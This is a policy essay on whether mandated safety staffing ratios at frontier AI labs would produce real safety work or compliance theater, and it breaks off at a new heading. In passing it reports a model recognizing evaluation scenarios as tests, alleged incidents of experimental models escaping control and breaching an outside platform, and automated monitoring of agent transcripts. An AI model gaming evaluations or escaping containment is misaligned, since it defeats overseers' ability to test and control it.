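# Mandated safety staffing ratios in AI labs: real safety work or compliance theater?

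## What a safety staffing ratio is and how AI labs are staffed now

A safety staffing ratio is a rule that would require an AI developer to assign a minimum share of its staff to safety work. It would most naturally apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Safety staff are people whose main job is to find, measure or reduce the harm a company's AI systems could do. Some test whether a new model would help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Others study why models deceive their users, or build software that monitors models in use. Safety staff are a small minority of the workforce, and each company currently decides how many to employ.

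A ratio would take part of that decision away from the company. But it might produce only ceremonial compliance, commonly called compliance theater, in which a company visibly meets the rule without changing its actual safety work.

### The ratio and its base

The rule is S / N ≥ r, where S is the number of safety staff, N is the total they are compared with (the base), and r is the minimum share. A careful rule would count in full-time equivalents, where one unit is one full-time worker's hours, whether one person or several people work them.

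The ratio depends heavily on the choice of N, the denominator. Take an invented lab with 4,000 employees, of whom 1,000 are researchers. It has 160 safety staff, 120 of whom do research. Its safety ratio is 4 percent of all staff but 12 percent of researchers. If timesheets showed that the 160 spent a quarter of their hours on ordinary product work, safety work would make up 3 percent of all staff hours. The lab would therefore pass a 10 percent rule that counted only researchers and fail one based on all staff or hours. It could also raise its all-staff ratio without hiring anybody, by moving sales or support staff to a contractor.

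A ratio could also be based on money, which covers equipment and outside contracts as well as salaries, or on computing power ("compute"). AI research uses so much compute that safety researchers can do little without it, so some proposals don't count staff at all. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that government could require companies to spend some percentage of their compute on safety research. In 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of its secured compute to such work.

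One clear advantage of compute is that outsiders can detect and measure it. But *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) points out that it is harder to tell safety research from capability research (work that makes models more powerful), and that legitimate safety research can also advance capability. Someone still has to classify the work, whether the ratio is based on compute or staff.

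Gan's paper also estimates how much a larger safety share might reduce risk, which is rare. Its starting scenario gives 50 percent of a lab's compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. In the model, moving compute from customers to safety, most heavily in the early months, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent with a more optimistic starting guess. The starting probabilities are judgments, and so is the premise that safety research builds knowledge that reduces every later danger, which is most of what is in dispute about a staffing rule.

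### From a headcount to lower risk

Between a headcount and a safer world lies a chain of five links:

1. The company counts enough people as safety staff to satisfy the rule.
2. Those people spend their working time on safety.
3. Their work turns up problems that the company would otherwise have missed.
4. Managers decide differently about training, release or resources because of what safety staff found or said.
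5. The changed decisions lower the risk of harm.

A staffing ratio directly affects only the first link. Someone with "safety" in their job title may spend the week drafting launch documents. A team doing serious research may have no access to the newest model, or too few chips to test it properly. A worrying result may go to a manager who has already promised a release date. And a company may hold back a dangerous model, but the risk hardly changes if a competitor releases a similar one a month later.

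As a rough illustration, if each of the four steps from one link to the next succeeds 70% of the time, independently of the others, an added safety post lowers risk about one time in four (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). The steps are probably not independent, because a lab whose managers listen to safety staff is also likely to give them access to models and chips. Extra staff would then do the most good at companies that were already inclined to hire them, and the least at the companies the mandate is meant to change.

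### How many people work on safety now

No AI company has to publish how many safety staff it employs, so outsiders have to estimate. Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson published "a rough estimate" in March 2026 in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026). Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column on a news-curation site, gives the figures as about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent.

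The average for the four companies greatly overstates xAI's safety staffing, because the companies vary widely. Mentat puts xAI's safety team at two or three people and OpenAI's at roughly 200, though these numbers may not come from Olson's reporting. If they do fit the same total, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have about 170 safety staff between them.

A larger problem is that Olson's column does not disclose how it counted safety staff. Mentat notes this, and also that "safety" can cover alignment research (making models pursue the goals their developers intend), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), trust and safety (policing what users do with it) and policy. A count that included every content moderator could easily be double one that included only researchers, and both could be called safety headcount. The 3.4 percent figure is good evidence that the share is small,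 but it does not reliably show whether a given company would pass a 3 percent or 5 percent rule.

The size of Olson's count, 373 safety staff among 11,000 employees at four companies, is at least believable. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the whole field, including organizations outside the big labs, had about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety research and 500 in non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. A 10 percent mandate would require the four companies to transfer about 730 people from other teams, or to hire about 810 if nobody moved. Either way, they would have at least as many safety staff as the entire field had in 2025.

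The count is also out of date. According to Mentat, news came out days after the column appeared that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce during 2026. If a company doubles in size while its safety team stays the same, its ratio halves. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI merged its safety and research organizations under a new vice-president in July, as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left the company. The merger may bring safety work closer to the people who build the models, or it may dissolve that work. It also makes S harder to count, because the organization chart no longer separates the safety department from research.

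### Safety's share of published research

The labs' publications offer another way to estimate their safety effort. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publication index. Finke used a language model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded the safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a curve over time for each company. Safety's share fell steadily at Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for safety, while it rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind.

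That last result looks unreliable. Commenters on a cross-post of Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* pointed out that the collection missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company puts much of its safety work. This omission makes Anthropic's safety share look too low. They also objected that labs rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, while Google DeepMind publishes natural science work that has little to do with language models. Leaving out unpublished capability research makes every lab's safety share look too high. Finke accepted that the link between publications and actual effort is doubtful, and said the method's main fault is that it gives a blog post and a research paper equal weight. Publication counts may show roughly where a lab's public attention is going, but a regulator could not use them to enforce a staffing minimum.

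### What the law requires

The main frontier AI laws of California, New York and the European Union set no safety staffing ratio. They deal mostly with plans and reports.

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, and it puts stricter duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarizes those duties. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risk. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. It must also give staff an anonymous internal channel for warnings, and the law protects employees responsible for risk assessment from retaliation when they report a serious danger.

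Developers largely choose what goes into their frameworks. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these plans. But a company must follow the framework it publishes or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. A minimum safety headcount written into a lab's framework would therefore be enforceable. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, resembles the California law but requires incident reports within 72 hours and more detailed frameworks.

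The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI comes closest to a staffing rule. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all signed the safety chapter. The July 2025 text commits signatories to defining who in the company is responsible for managing the gravest risks. According to Kodama and Chen, they must also resource their risk management teams appropriately, keep those teams independent, and give them incentives to estimate risk correctly. Evaluators should have adequate compute, staff and engineering support, and the recommended norm is at least twenty business days of access to a model before release. Kodama and Chen gave August 2026 as the start of enforcement. The code sets no numbers for "appropriate" or "adequate", so a regulator who thought a team of three was too small would have to argue the point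 case by case.

Bills that have not become law follow much the same pattern. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes up to June 2026. The four duties that recur throughout are to write a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks and mitigate them. A staffing minimum is not among them. CSIS also found that the most demanding state proposals failed, while those close to existing industry practice passed. That is a bad sign for a staffing ratio, which most labs would have to hire hundreds of people to meet.

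The politics have shifted since then. In early December 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described three federal bills that would each create a new regulator within the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. California's proposed Assure Act, AB 1, would place outside auditors in the major AI companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

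Another California bill comes closer to a ratio. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the Keeping Human Control of AI Act would make leading developers publish monthly how much compute they use for safety and how much for advancing capabilities, with independent evaluators checking the figures. That would make both parts of a ratio public, measured in compute instead of staff, but the bill sets no minimum for safety. The only share it caps is the compute that companies may devote to AI systems that build more capable successors. News reports on these bills describe no required headcount.

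### The one-third proposal and the argument over a ratio

The idea of a fixed share for safety owes much to *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which *Science* published in May 2024. The paper, by 25 researchers including some of the most prominent in the field, called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. It cited an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concerned safety, and argued that bigger models alone would not solve the open problems.

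Their 33 percent and Olson's 3.4 percent don't show that the labs fall short by a factor of ten, because the 33 percent is a share of research money, including the cost of chips, while the 3.4 percent is a share of everyone on the payroll, including lawyers and salespeople. The one-third call was also an appeal to companies and funders, so turning it into a legal minimum for staff needs a separate justification.

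That defense starts with how easy a ratio is to check. An inspector can do most of the checking with a payroll list and job descriptions, without having to judge whether a particular model is dangerous, which the company will nearly always know more about than the state. A minimum also protects a safety team when money is short or a launch is close, which is when managers are most tempted to move its staff to other work. Bengio and colleagues warn that competition drives corner-cutting, and a lab that would like a larger safety team may hesitate to pay for one while its rivals spend the same money on faster progress. A mandate would remove that disadvantage among the companies it covers, because all of them would have to hire.

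However, a regulator can learn little from headcount about what safety staff accomplish. Ten people who understand how a model fails may be worth more than a hundred who fill in templates, but the hundred would count for more under a ratio. The cheapest way to comply is to give security engineers, content moderators and policy staff safety titles without changing their work. Most seriously, a ratio doesn't give anyone access to an unreleased model, a place in the meeting that decides on release, or the authority to halt a training run. A lab with one safety researcher for every two other employees could still release a model over the objections of every safety researcher.

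## Why organizations comply on paper without changing what they do

Sociologists have a well-developed explanation for safety departments that do little for safety, which goes back to Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). Meyer and Rowan asked why organization charts so often fail to describe how people work. They concluded that organizations adopt many departments and procedures because outsiders expect them, whether or not these help with the work.

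### How a department drifts away from the work

The process starts when lawmakers, courts, professions and the public come to see certain structures as the mark of a responsible organization. Meyer and Rowan call these beliefs "myths". They may be true, but people take them for granted without checking the results. In one of their examples, once workplace safety became a public concern, firms needed safety rules, departments and programs to avoid looking negligent.

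The organization then adopts the expected structures, and investors, employees and government agencies trust it more as a result. Its managers can also defend themselves when something goes wrong by showing that they followed prudent procedures. Meyer and Rowan remark that economic forecasts can protect managers in this way even if nobody reads or believes them.

The formal structure eventually interferes with the work, because general rules fit particular cases badly and money spent on appearances doesn't help get the work done. Dropping the structure or admitting that it doesn't work would lose the organization the trust it had gained, so it usually keeps the structure and lets the work depart from it. Meyer and Rowan call this decoupling. Managers hand awkward tasks to professionals and avoid inspecting their work closely. They also redefine goals as activities, so that a hospital's goal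 becomes treating patients instead of curing them. An AI lab could likewise count the evaluations it ran instead of the dangers it found.

Finally, the organization avoids serious inspection, which would expose the gap. Accreditors, boards and government agencies often go along with this, accepting credentials and job categories at face value because that is more predictable than checking. Ramoglu, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2024) argue in *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* that some policymakers know they are promoting a ritual and silently expect organizations to treat it as one. A legislature that mainly wanted to be seen doing something about AI might be satisfied with a headcount.

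Organizations can comply on paper without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan thought that staff in such organizations are often sincere and work hard behind the scenes to make things function. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational corporations and found that firms under identical pressure decoupled policy from practice for different reasons. Some managers faked compliance on purpose because outsiders couldn't see what they were doing. Others, whom a regulator looking only for deception would miss, drifted into decoupling while trying to satisfy people who wanted incompatible things.

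Meyer and Rowan's paper presents a theory with illustrations but no data. Other researchers have tested parts of it. In *Explaining Institutional Decoupling* (2001), Westphal and Zajac followed large US corporations that announced plans in the late 1980s and early 1990s to buy back their own shares, which investors like. Buybacks are a convenient test because anyone can compare the announcement with the money spent. Some companies never carried out their plans, and this was more common where top executives had power over their boards.

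The theory also applies more to some organizations than others. Meyer and Rowan expected the most decoupling where outsiders can't easily judge the product, as in schools and research units. Customers can inspect a car and reject it, but it is much harder to show that a school has taught a student badly. A frontier developer has both kinds of product. Customers learn within hours whether a new model writes good code, while hardly anyone can tell whether the safety team prevented a disaster. One would therefore expect managers to control product teams tightly and leave the safety team alone, which gives the safety team freedom but not much influence.

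### A policy nobody follows and a practice that doesn't help

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two kinds of decoupling. The first is between policy and practice, when an organization doesn't do what it promised. The second is between means and ends, when it does what it promised but the activity doesn't serve its purpose. Bromley and Powell think researchers have concentrated on the first kind, while the second has become more common and does more damage.

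In 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of its secured compute to safety research. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team meant to receive it never got that share and that the company repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

A lab can run every danger test its policy promises and still fall short of the tests' purpose if the model can tell when it is being tested. Anthropic's 2025 safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the model recognizing some test scenarios as tests and saying so. Anthropic did the testing and published the problem, but good behavior in a test the model recognizes is weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use.

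Bromley and Powell list three consequences when organizations monitor activities whose link to the goal is unclear. Internal structures grow more complex, reform never ends, and resources often move away from the core goal. In a lab, that could mean creating a committee to check evaluation reports, redesigning it every year, and diverting researchers' time to preparing for it.

A well-enforced staffing ratio would mostly address the gap between policy and practice, because an inspector could check whether the promised staff exist. It might widen the gap between practice and results. To count staff consistently, a regulator needs a uniform definition of safety work, and such a definition best fits work that looks alike across companies. An unusual investigation into why one model behaves strangely may be more useful than another standard report, but it is harder to classify.

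The safety researchers Drew Rae and David Provan drew a similar distinction in *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019) between "safety work", which is what an organization does in the name of safety, and the "safety of work", which is how well its operations actually avoid harm. They divide safety work into four types. An AI lab does social safety work when its chief executive tells an all-staff meeting how much safety matters, demonstrated safety work when it prepares a report to reassure a regulator, and administrative safety work when it keeps its risk register up to date. The fourth type, physical safety work, directly changes the working environment, and the closest equivalent in a lab would be retraining a model or restricting what it can access.

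Rae and Provan see some value in the other three, which a company may need to keep its license or its employees' confidence. But a company can do a great deal of all three without making an accident less likely, and under a staffing ratio, an hour spent on any of them would count the same as an hour spent fixing a model.

### How companies come to define the law they must obey

The sociologist Lauren Edelman explained how paper compliance can come to satisfy the law itself, using the Civil Rights Act of 1964 as her main case. According to the summary of her 1992 paper in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, the act prohibited employment discrimination but didn't clearly define it, so employers had to work out what compliance meant. Edelman argued that organizations have the most latitude to do this when a law is ambiguous, regulates procedures more than results, and is weakly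 enforced.

Employers responded by creating visible structures, such as equal opportunity offices, grievance procedures and written anti-discrimination policies. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these to other employers as good practice, and within a few decades they were widespread. Many of the offices had no real authority to change how managers behaved. Employers' lawyers then presented the structures in court as evidence of fair treatment, and judges began to accept them. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, meaning that organizations partly shape the content of the law that is supposed to regulate them.

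*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same data to find out who won, and describes the method in detail. Law students with at least 100 hours of training read every opinion and recorded, for each of 45 types of structure, whether the judge mentioned it, thought it relevant to discrimination, and deferred to it. Judges counted as deferring if they treated a structure as a sign of fairness without seriously asking whether it worked, or while admitting that it didn't.

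In one New York case, the employer's harassment policy required an employee to complain first to her supervisor, who was the alleged harasser. The policy also didn't guarantee her protection from retaliation. The court acknowledged these defects but still ruled for the employer, reasoning that "any reasonable policy will do."

Judges deferred more often over time. Trial courts deferred in 20 to 30 percent of opinions during the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35 percent by 1999. The researchers found no deference in the appeals courts before 1980, but by the mid-1990s it appeared in almost 30 percent of cases. Judges deferred most when the employee had little power and when the case depended on something they couldn't observe, such as the employer's intentions.

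Employers also won more often when judges deferred to their structures. In Krieger and colleagues' basic regression, each structure that a judge deferred to had a coefficient of −1.10, which multiplies the employee's odds of even a partial victory by about 0.33 (e⁻¹·¹⁰). An employee with an even chance would drop to about one in four. The coefficient for a structure that the judge examined and found adequate was almost the same, at −1.19, so an unexamined structure helped the employer nearly as much as one that had passed examination.

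Krieger and colleagues accept that judges may have decided first and cited the structures afterwards, which written opinions can't rule out. But they found the same pattern among opinions by the same judge, and in a subset of 450 rulings on employers' requests to end a case without trial, where the law forbids judges to draw inferences in the employer's favor. That makes it less likely that judges were using the structures as a deliberate excuse. The sample also leaves out the many complaints that never reached a judge's opinion.

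I would expect the same temptation in AI cases.

Whether a lab took reasonable care is about as hard to observe as an employer's intentions, so after an accident, a safety department of the legally required size would be appealing evidence of care. An EU official deciding whether a company resourced its risk management "appropriately" could rely on the same number. Such inferences would be even easier to draw than in the civil rights cases, because the civil rights statutes never required an equal opportunity office, whereas a staffing law would specify the safety staffing it required. A legislature could guard against this by stating in the law that meeting the ratio is no defense to any other claim.

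In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, Krawiec (2003) noted that several areas of American law, including environmental, employment, securities and health care law, reduce or remove a company's liability if it can show an "effective" internal compliance structure. Krawiec found little evidence that such structures reduce misconduct and growing evidence that they don't, and concluded that they may be largely window dressing. That judgment predates the research on risk officers that followed the 2008 financial crisis, but the concern about incentives doesn't depend on it. A company that gets the legal benefit just by having a compliance department has less reason to pay for one that works.

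### When the paper structure becomes real

Decoupling can also be reversed. Tim Hallett spent two years observing an urban elementary school for *The Myth Incarnate* (2010). The school had long endorsed accountability in principle while teachers ran their classrooms much as they liked. Then a new principal, who believed in the official policy and had authority over the teachers, began checking that they followed it. Hallett calls this "recoupling". Teachers described the result as "turmoil", and the study doesn't show that the children learned more. But it does show that a later manager can enforce a policy that had been only a formality.

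People a company hires for show may still take the job seriously. Edelman's 1992 paper allows that the staff of an equal opportunity office can come to push for the law's aims inside the firm. Safety researchers seem quite likely to do the same, since many chose the field because they worry about the technology. In a larger team, they would also have colleagues to back them up in an argument. Meyer and Rowan write that a unit gains internal power when it does well on measures outsiders care about, so even a staffing ratio met for show may give a safety team some leverage.

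The best evidence for a numerical rule comes from the same field as the court study. Krieger and colleagues cite research by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) on what employers did to promote women and minorities. Diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programs did little, but goals and timetables for which the employer was accountable increased the number of women and minority managers.

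An employer can meet a safety staffing ratio without lowering risk, because the number of safety staff is only a means to that end. The rules on women in management set targets for the number they were meant to change. Supporters of a staffing ratio could reasonably say they are proposing the same kind of rule, but a closer equivalent would be a target for how many serious defects a lab fixes before release. A lab could game that too, by calling more defects serious.

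### Proxy and performative compliance in AI firms

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a company that sells an AI system. The vendor chooses how open the system is to checking and how much effort to put into reducing harm. Its customer then decides how closely to monitor the system, and a regulator can punish the vendor only if there is evidence. Extra openness costs money and makes punishment more likely, so the vendor provides exactly the required minimum. If it also does less to reduce harm than would be best for society, Burnat and Davidson call the outcome proxy compliance.

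While some risk of harm remains, the vendor's effort is e = (λF/k)(H + Δ). λF is the scale of the penalty, and k is the cost of effort. H is the vendor's exposure to evidence from its own openness and the customer's monitoring, and Δ is the added exposure from independent audits. In the worked example, the probability of harm is 0.6 if the vendor does nothing. It falls only to 0.37 when the customer can't easily switch suppliers and there are no audits. Easier switching lowers it to 0.27, and adding strong independent audits brings it to zero.

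These numbers are invented for illustration, and the model concerns business customers, not catastrophes. Still, a staffing ratio would be another visible minimum, and a vendor like the one in the model would meet it exactly and do no more. In the model, a higher minimum of openness reduces harm because it produces evidence. But with the same numbers and no audits, eliminating harm would require raising the minimum from 0.2 to about 0.92 on a scale that ends at 1. Extra safety staff would have a comparable effect only if their findings reached somebody who could penalize the company. Burnat and Davidson also warn that audits themselves can become ceremonial.

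Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House. They found that partial compliance was widespread and that companies used marketing material as reporting.

For *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) held a 90-minute workshop at an AI startup in November 2025. Seven engineers and developers and a product owner discussed 14 requirements drawn from the EU AI Act and ranked them by impact and effort. The participants were keen on requirements that helped users or themselves. The requirement for automatic logs, for example, matched their own wish to trace errors that customers reported. They rated technical documentation and formal risk management as high effort and low impact because they thought this work mainly served auditors. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos expect people to give such requirements "performative"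 treatment, ticking the box and moving on.

This was one small company with no high-risk products, and Jarvers was its AI governance officer, so the participants were giving opinions on a colleague's job. A frontier developer has far more money and specialized staff. But seven of the eight participants agreed, even after the workshop, that governance requirements compete with product quality for time and resources, and that conflict would probably persist at a lab racing to release a model.

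### Which conditions a staffing ratio meets

Four conditions seem to determine whether a formal structure changes what an organization does: how ambiguous the rule is, what inspectors can check, how much real compliance costs the core business, and whether the staff believe in it. A staffing ratio removes some of the ambiguity, because "five percent" leaves much less room for interpretation than "appropriate resources". But the definition of safety staff would still be vague, and companies and their lawyers would have the same opportunity to interpret it that employers had with the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

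Inspections of payroll and working hours would make it difficult for a lab to maintain a completely fictional safety department, but the lab could still have one that is busy and ineffective.

Whether safety staff believe in the work depends on whom the company hires. A researcher who joined to prevent disasters may push for changes that no rule requires, whereas a product engineer with a new job title probably won't. The ratio counts both equally, and it can't give either of them the authority that Hallett's principal had over the people whose work needed to change.

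Companies comply only on paper when changing what they do would hurt the business. For a frontier developer, the salaries of the required safety staff are probably the smaller burden. Delaying a release while competitors go ahead may cost far more, and a staffing ratio is weakest here because it doesn't require any delay.

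## Who would be counted and where new safety staff would come from

Counts of the safety staff at one company can differ by a factor of eight. The 2025 count of the whole safety field listed 15 people in technical safety and 10 in governance at OpenAI, while Mentat put OpenAI's safety team at roughly 200 in March 2026. Hiring may explain some of the gap, but most of it probably comes from disagreement over which jobs are safety jobs. A law with a staffing minimum would have to settle whether each borderline employee counts.

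### The numerator

Any sensible definition of safety staff covers alignment researchers and the people who test whether a new model could help someone build a weapon. Security engineers are harder to classify. Some prevent thieves from copying a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or keep experimental agents inside their test environment. That work clearly reduces the harm AI could do. Focal News reports California's allegation that experimental OpenAI models escaped the company's control in the summer of 2026 and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents of lost control or access to outside networks. But other security engineers spend their time protecting payroll records, as they would at any large company.

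Content moderators reduce harm that is happening now, such as fraud by a chatbot's users. A lab with hundreds of millions of users needs many moderators, so it could fill most of a quota with them while nobody studied its next model. Policy staff may include both the person who writes the lab's catastrophic-risk framework and the person who lobbies against the bill requiring one. Likewise, one lawyer in the legal department might draft incident reports for the state while another works on leases. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) reports three openings at Anthropic for lawyers to negotiate data-center contracts.

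Counting staff in full-time equivalents helps with mixed jobs, since a lawyer who spends one day a week on incident reports would count as 0.2, but it doesn't help when a single hour of work serves two purposes.

### Work that makes a model both safer and easier to sell

This problem is severe in alignment research. A newly trained language model only continues the text it receives. To make it follow instructions, a lab can ask people to compare its answers, train a second model to predict which answers they prefer, and adjust the language model until the second model scores its answers highly. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) did this at OpenAI in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The adjusted model was more truthful and produced less toxic text. People also preferred its answers to those of a model more than a hundred times larger, so a lab has good reason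 to do this work even if it doesn't care about safety.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) looked for the same overlap in safety measurement by comparing dozens of models' scores on safety tests with the models' general capability. Many of the safety scores rose along with capability and training compute, so a lab could present an ordinary improvement in its model as progress on safety. They proposed reserving the word "safety" for research goals that are measurably separate from general capability.

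That works better for tests than for people, because nobody can calculate a correlation for an employee. More recently, Dean and Larsen (2026) proposed sorting the work itself in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They want companies to disclose how much compute goes to capabilities, counting anything that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases.

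Their strict line would also suit a staffing minimum. A lab will pay people to make its models follow instructions even without a law, so counting them toward the minimum gives the public nothing new. The mandate is most useful for work that customers won't pay for, such as checking whether a model behaves differently when it thinks nobody is watching. But a strict rule would treat a researcher who builds safety into the main training process as a capabilities researcher, and the lab might respond by moving safety staff into a separate department, where they count but have less contact with the model.

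### The denominator

Under a 10 percent rule, a lab must add one safety employee for every nine employees it adds outside safety. At the moment, many of those nine would be in sales. Denain and Hutcheson analyzed job openings in early March 2026 and found that sales and related roles made up 31 percent of openings at Anthropic and 28 percent at OpenAI, up from 17 and 18 percent a year earlier. Research roles made up 12 and 7 percent. Openings are an imperfect measure of hiring, since one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none, but the shift toward sales is clear enough.

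If the ratio counted all employees, a company might have to hire more safety researchers because it opened a sales office in Tokyo, which seems odd. Excluding sales staff would avoid this, as would comparing safety staff with research staff only. But if only research staff counted, the company would have a reason to give its researchers other titles. This is easy in AI labs, where a "member of technical staff" can be either a researcher or an engineer.

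Parent companies create a bigger distortion. Google's sales organization sells Gemini, so Google DeepMind can have a small base while OpenAI and Anthropic have to count their own salespeople. Counting the whole parent company would make the base absurdly large. Alphabet had about 183,000 employees at the end of 2024, and a tenth of that is more than sixteen times the entire safety field in 2025.

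Contractors matter for the same reason. Denain and Hutcheson found 27 openings at xAI for people who produce or label training data, while other labs tend to outsource this work or hire for it less visibly. If the rule counted only people on the payroll, xAI would need more safety staff than a competitor that bought the same labor from a supplier. A fair rule would include contractors' hours in both halves of the ratio, which would mean inspecting the suppliers too.

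### Three ways to reach 10 percent

Suppose a new law requires 10 percent of a lab's employees to work on safety, and a lab with 5,000 employees has 170 who do. That is 3.4 percent, the same share as in Olson's count.

If the lab hires x safety staff, both the safety team and the total grow by x, so it needs (S + x) / (N + x) = r. Rearranging gives x = (rN − S) / (1 − r), which is (500 − 170) / 0.9, or 367 people after rounding up. The lab could also meet the ratio by giving 330 existing employees safety titles, or by transferring 3,300 non-safety employees to a contractor.

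| What the lab does | Safety staff | Total staff | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 170 | 5,000 | 3.4% |
| Hires 367 safety staff | 537 | 5,367 | 10.0% |
| Relabels 330 existing staff | 500 | 5,000 | 10.0% |
| Moves 3,300 other staff to contractors | 170 | 1,700 | 10.0% |
| Hires nobody for safety while its other staff double | 170 | 9,830 | 1.7% |
| Hires 367 safety staff, then its other staff double | 537 | 10,197 | 5.3% |

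Moving 3,300 people off the payroll is an extreme case, and it would probably be more trouble than hiring 367. Relabelling existing staff is the realistic worry, especially combined with some hiring. If the lab finds 200 security engineers and moderators to whom it can plausibly give safety titles, it needs to hire only 145 people.

Relabelling is also hard to distinguish from a real transfer of staff. A lab that moves 330 engineers from building models to testing them has the same payroll the next morning as one that only changes their titles, so an inspector would have to look at what the engineers do all day. A real transfer may do more for safety than outside hiring, since these engineers already know the company's systems and moving them slows the capability work they were doing.

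A fast-growing lab would quickly fall out of compliance. If the lab hires the 367 people it needs and its other staff then double, its safety share falls back to 5.3 percent and it has to hire another 537 safety staff. A law could allow a grace period, but a company that doubles every year would be in one most of the time.

### When AI agents do the research

These calculations assume that people do the work, which is becoming less true. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) graded the company's research and development tasks by how much of each its model Claude performed. According to Park's Korean summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), Claude led 26 percent of this work in August, and about 30,000 agents were active at once on the company's busiest internal platform. Claude led less than 1 percent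 of the work in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised.

These grades came from Claude too. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude investigate how each kind of task was done, and had separate Claude models assign the grades. An outside grader might put the share somewhat higher or lower, but the rise since February is too large to be an artifact of the grading.

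A headcount also doesn't show how much AI each person can use. If a lab let one safety researcher use $2,400 worth of AI a day, or $600,000 over 250 working days, it would be misleading to count that researcher the same as a colleague without such an allowance.

Agents can also do safety research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a project from April 2026 in which nine Claude agents worked on an open-ended safety problem, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing results. They closed 97 percent of a performance gap in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. Two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week. This was a single problem with a measurable score, which much of safety research lacks. Still, a staffing ratio would have counted only the two people.

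Safety monitoring is already mostly automated. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' activity a week for further checks, and that people review the 50 or so with the highest priority. Doubling the number of human reviewers would barely change the share of transcripts that people read. One good engineer with enough compute could improve the monitors, which might make a great deal of difference.

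The denominator can also change. If the lab in the table replaced 1,000 of its programmers and support staff with agents, its ratio would rise from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, even though its safety work would stay the same and development would probably speed up. Counting agents as staff would be worse, because a lab can start ten thousand of them in an afternoon.

How much people still matter depends partly on how labor and compute combine. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in AI software is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labor, human or AI, and C is research compute. Nobody fitted this formula to safety research, so the results here are only a rough guide. Going from 170 to 537 safety staff multiplies human labor by 3.2. If the team's compute stays the same,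 output rises only by a factor of 1.9 (3.2^0.55). If agents were already doing half the team's work and their number didn't change, the factor drops to about 1.5.

Tadepalli was arguing about why Anthropic has sped up, which is a separate question. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports an independent analysis that found the company developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The evaluation organization METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy them more compute, and concludes that this favors rules on research compute.

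### Counting computing power instead

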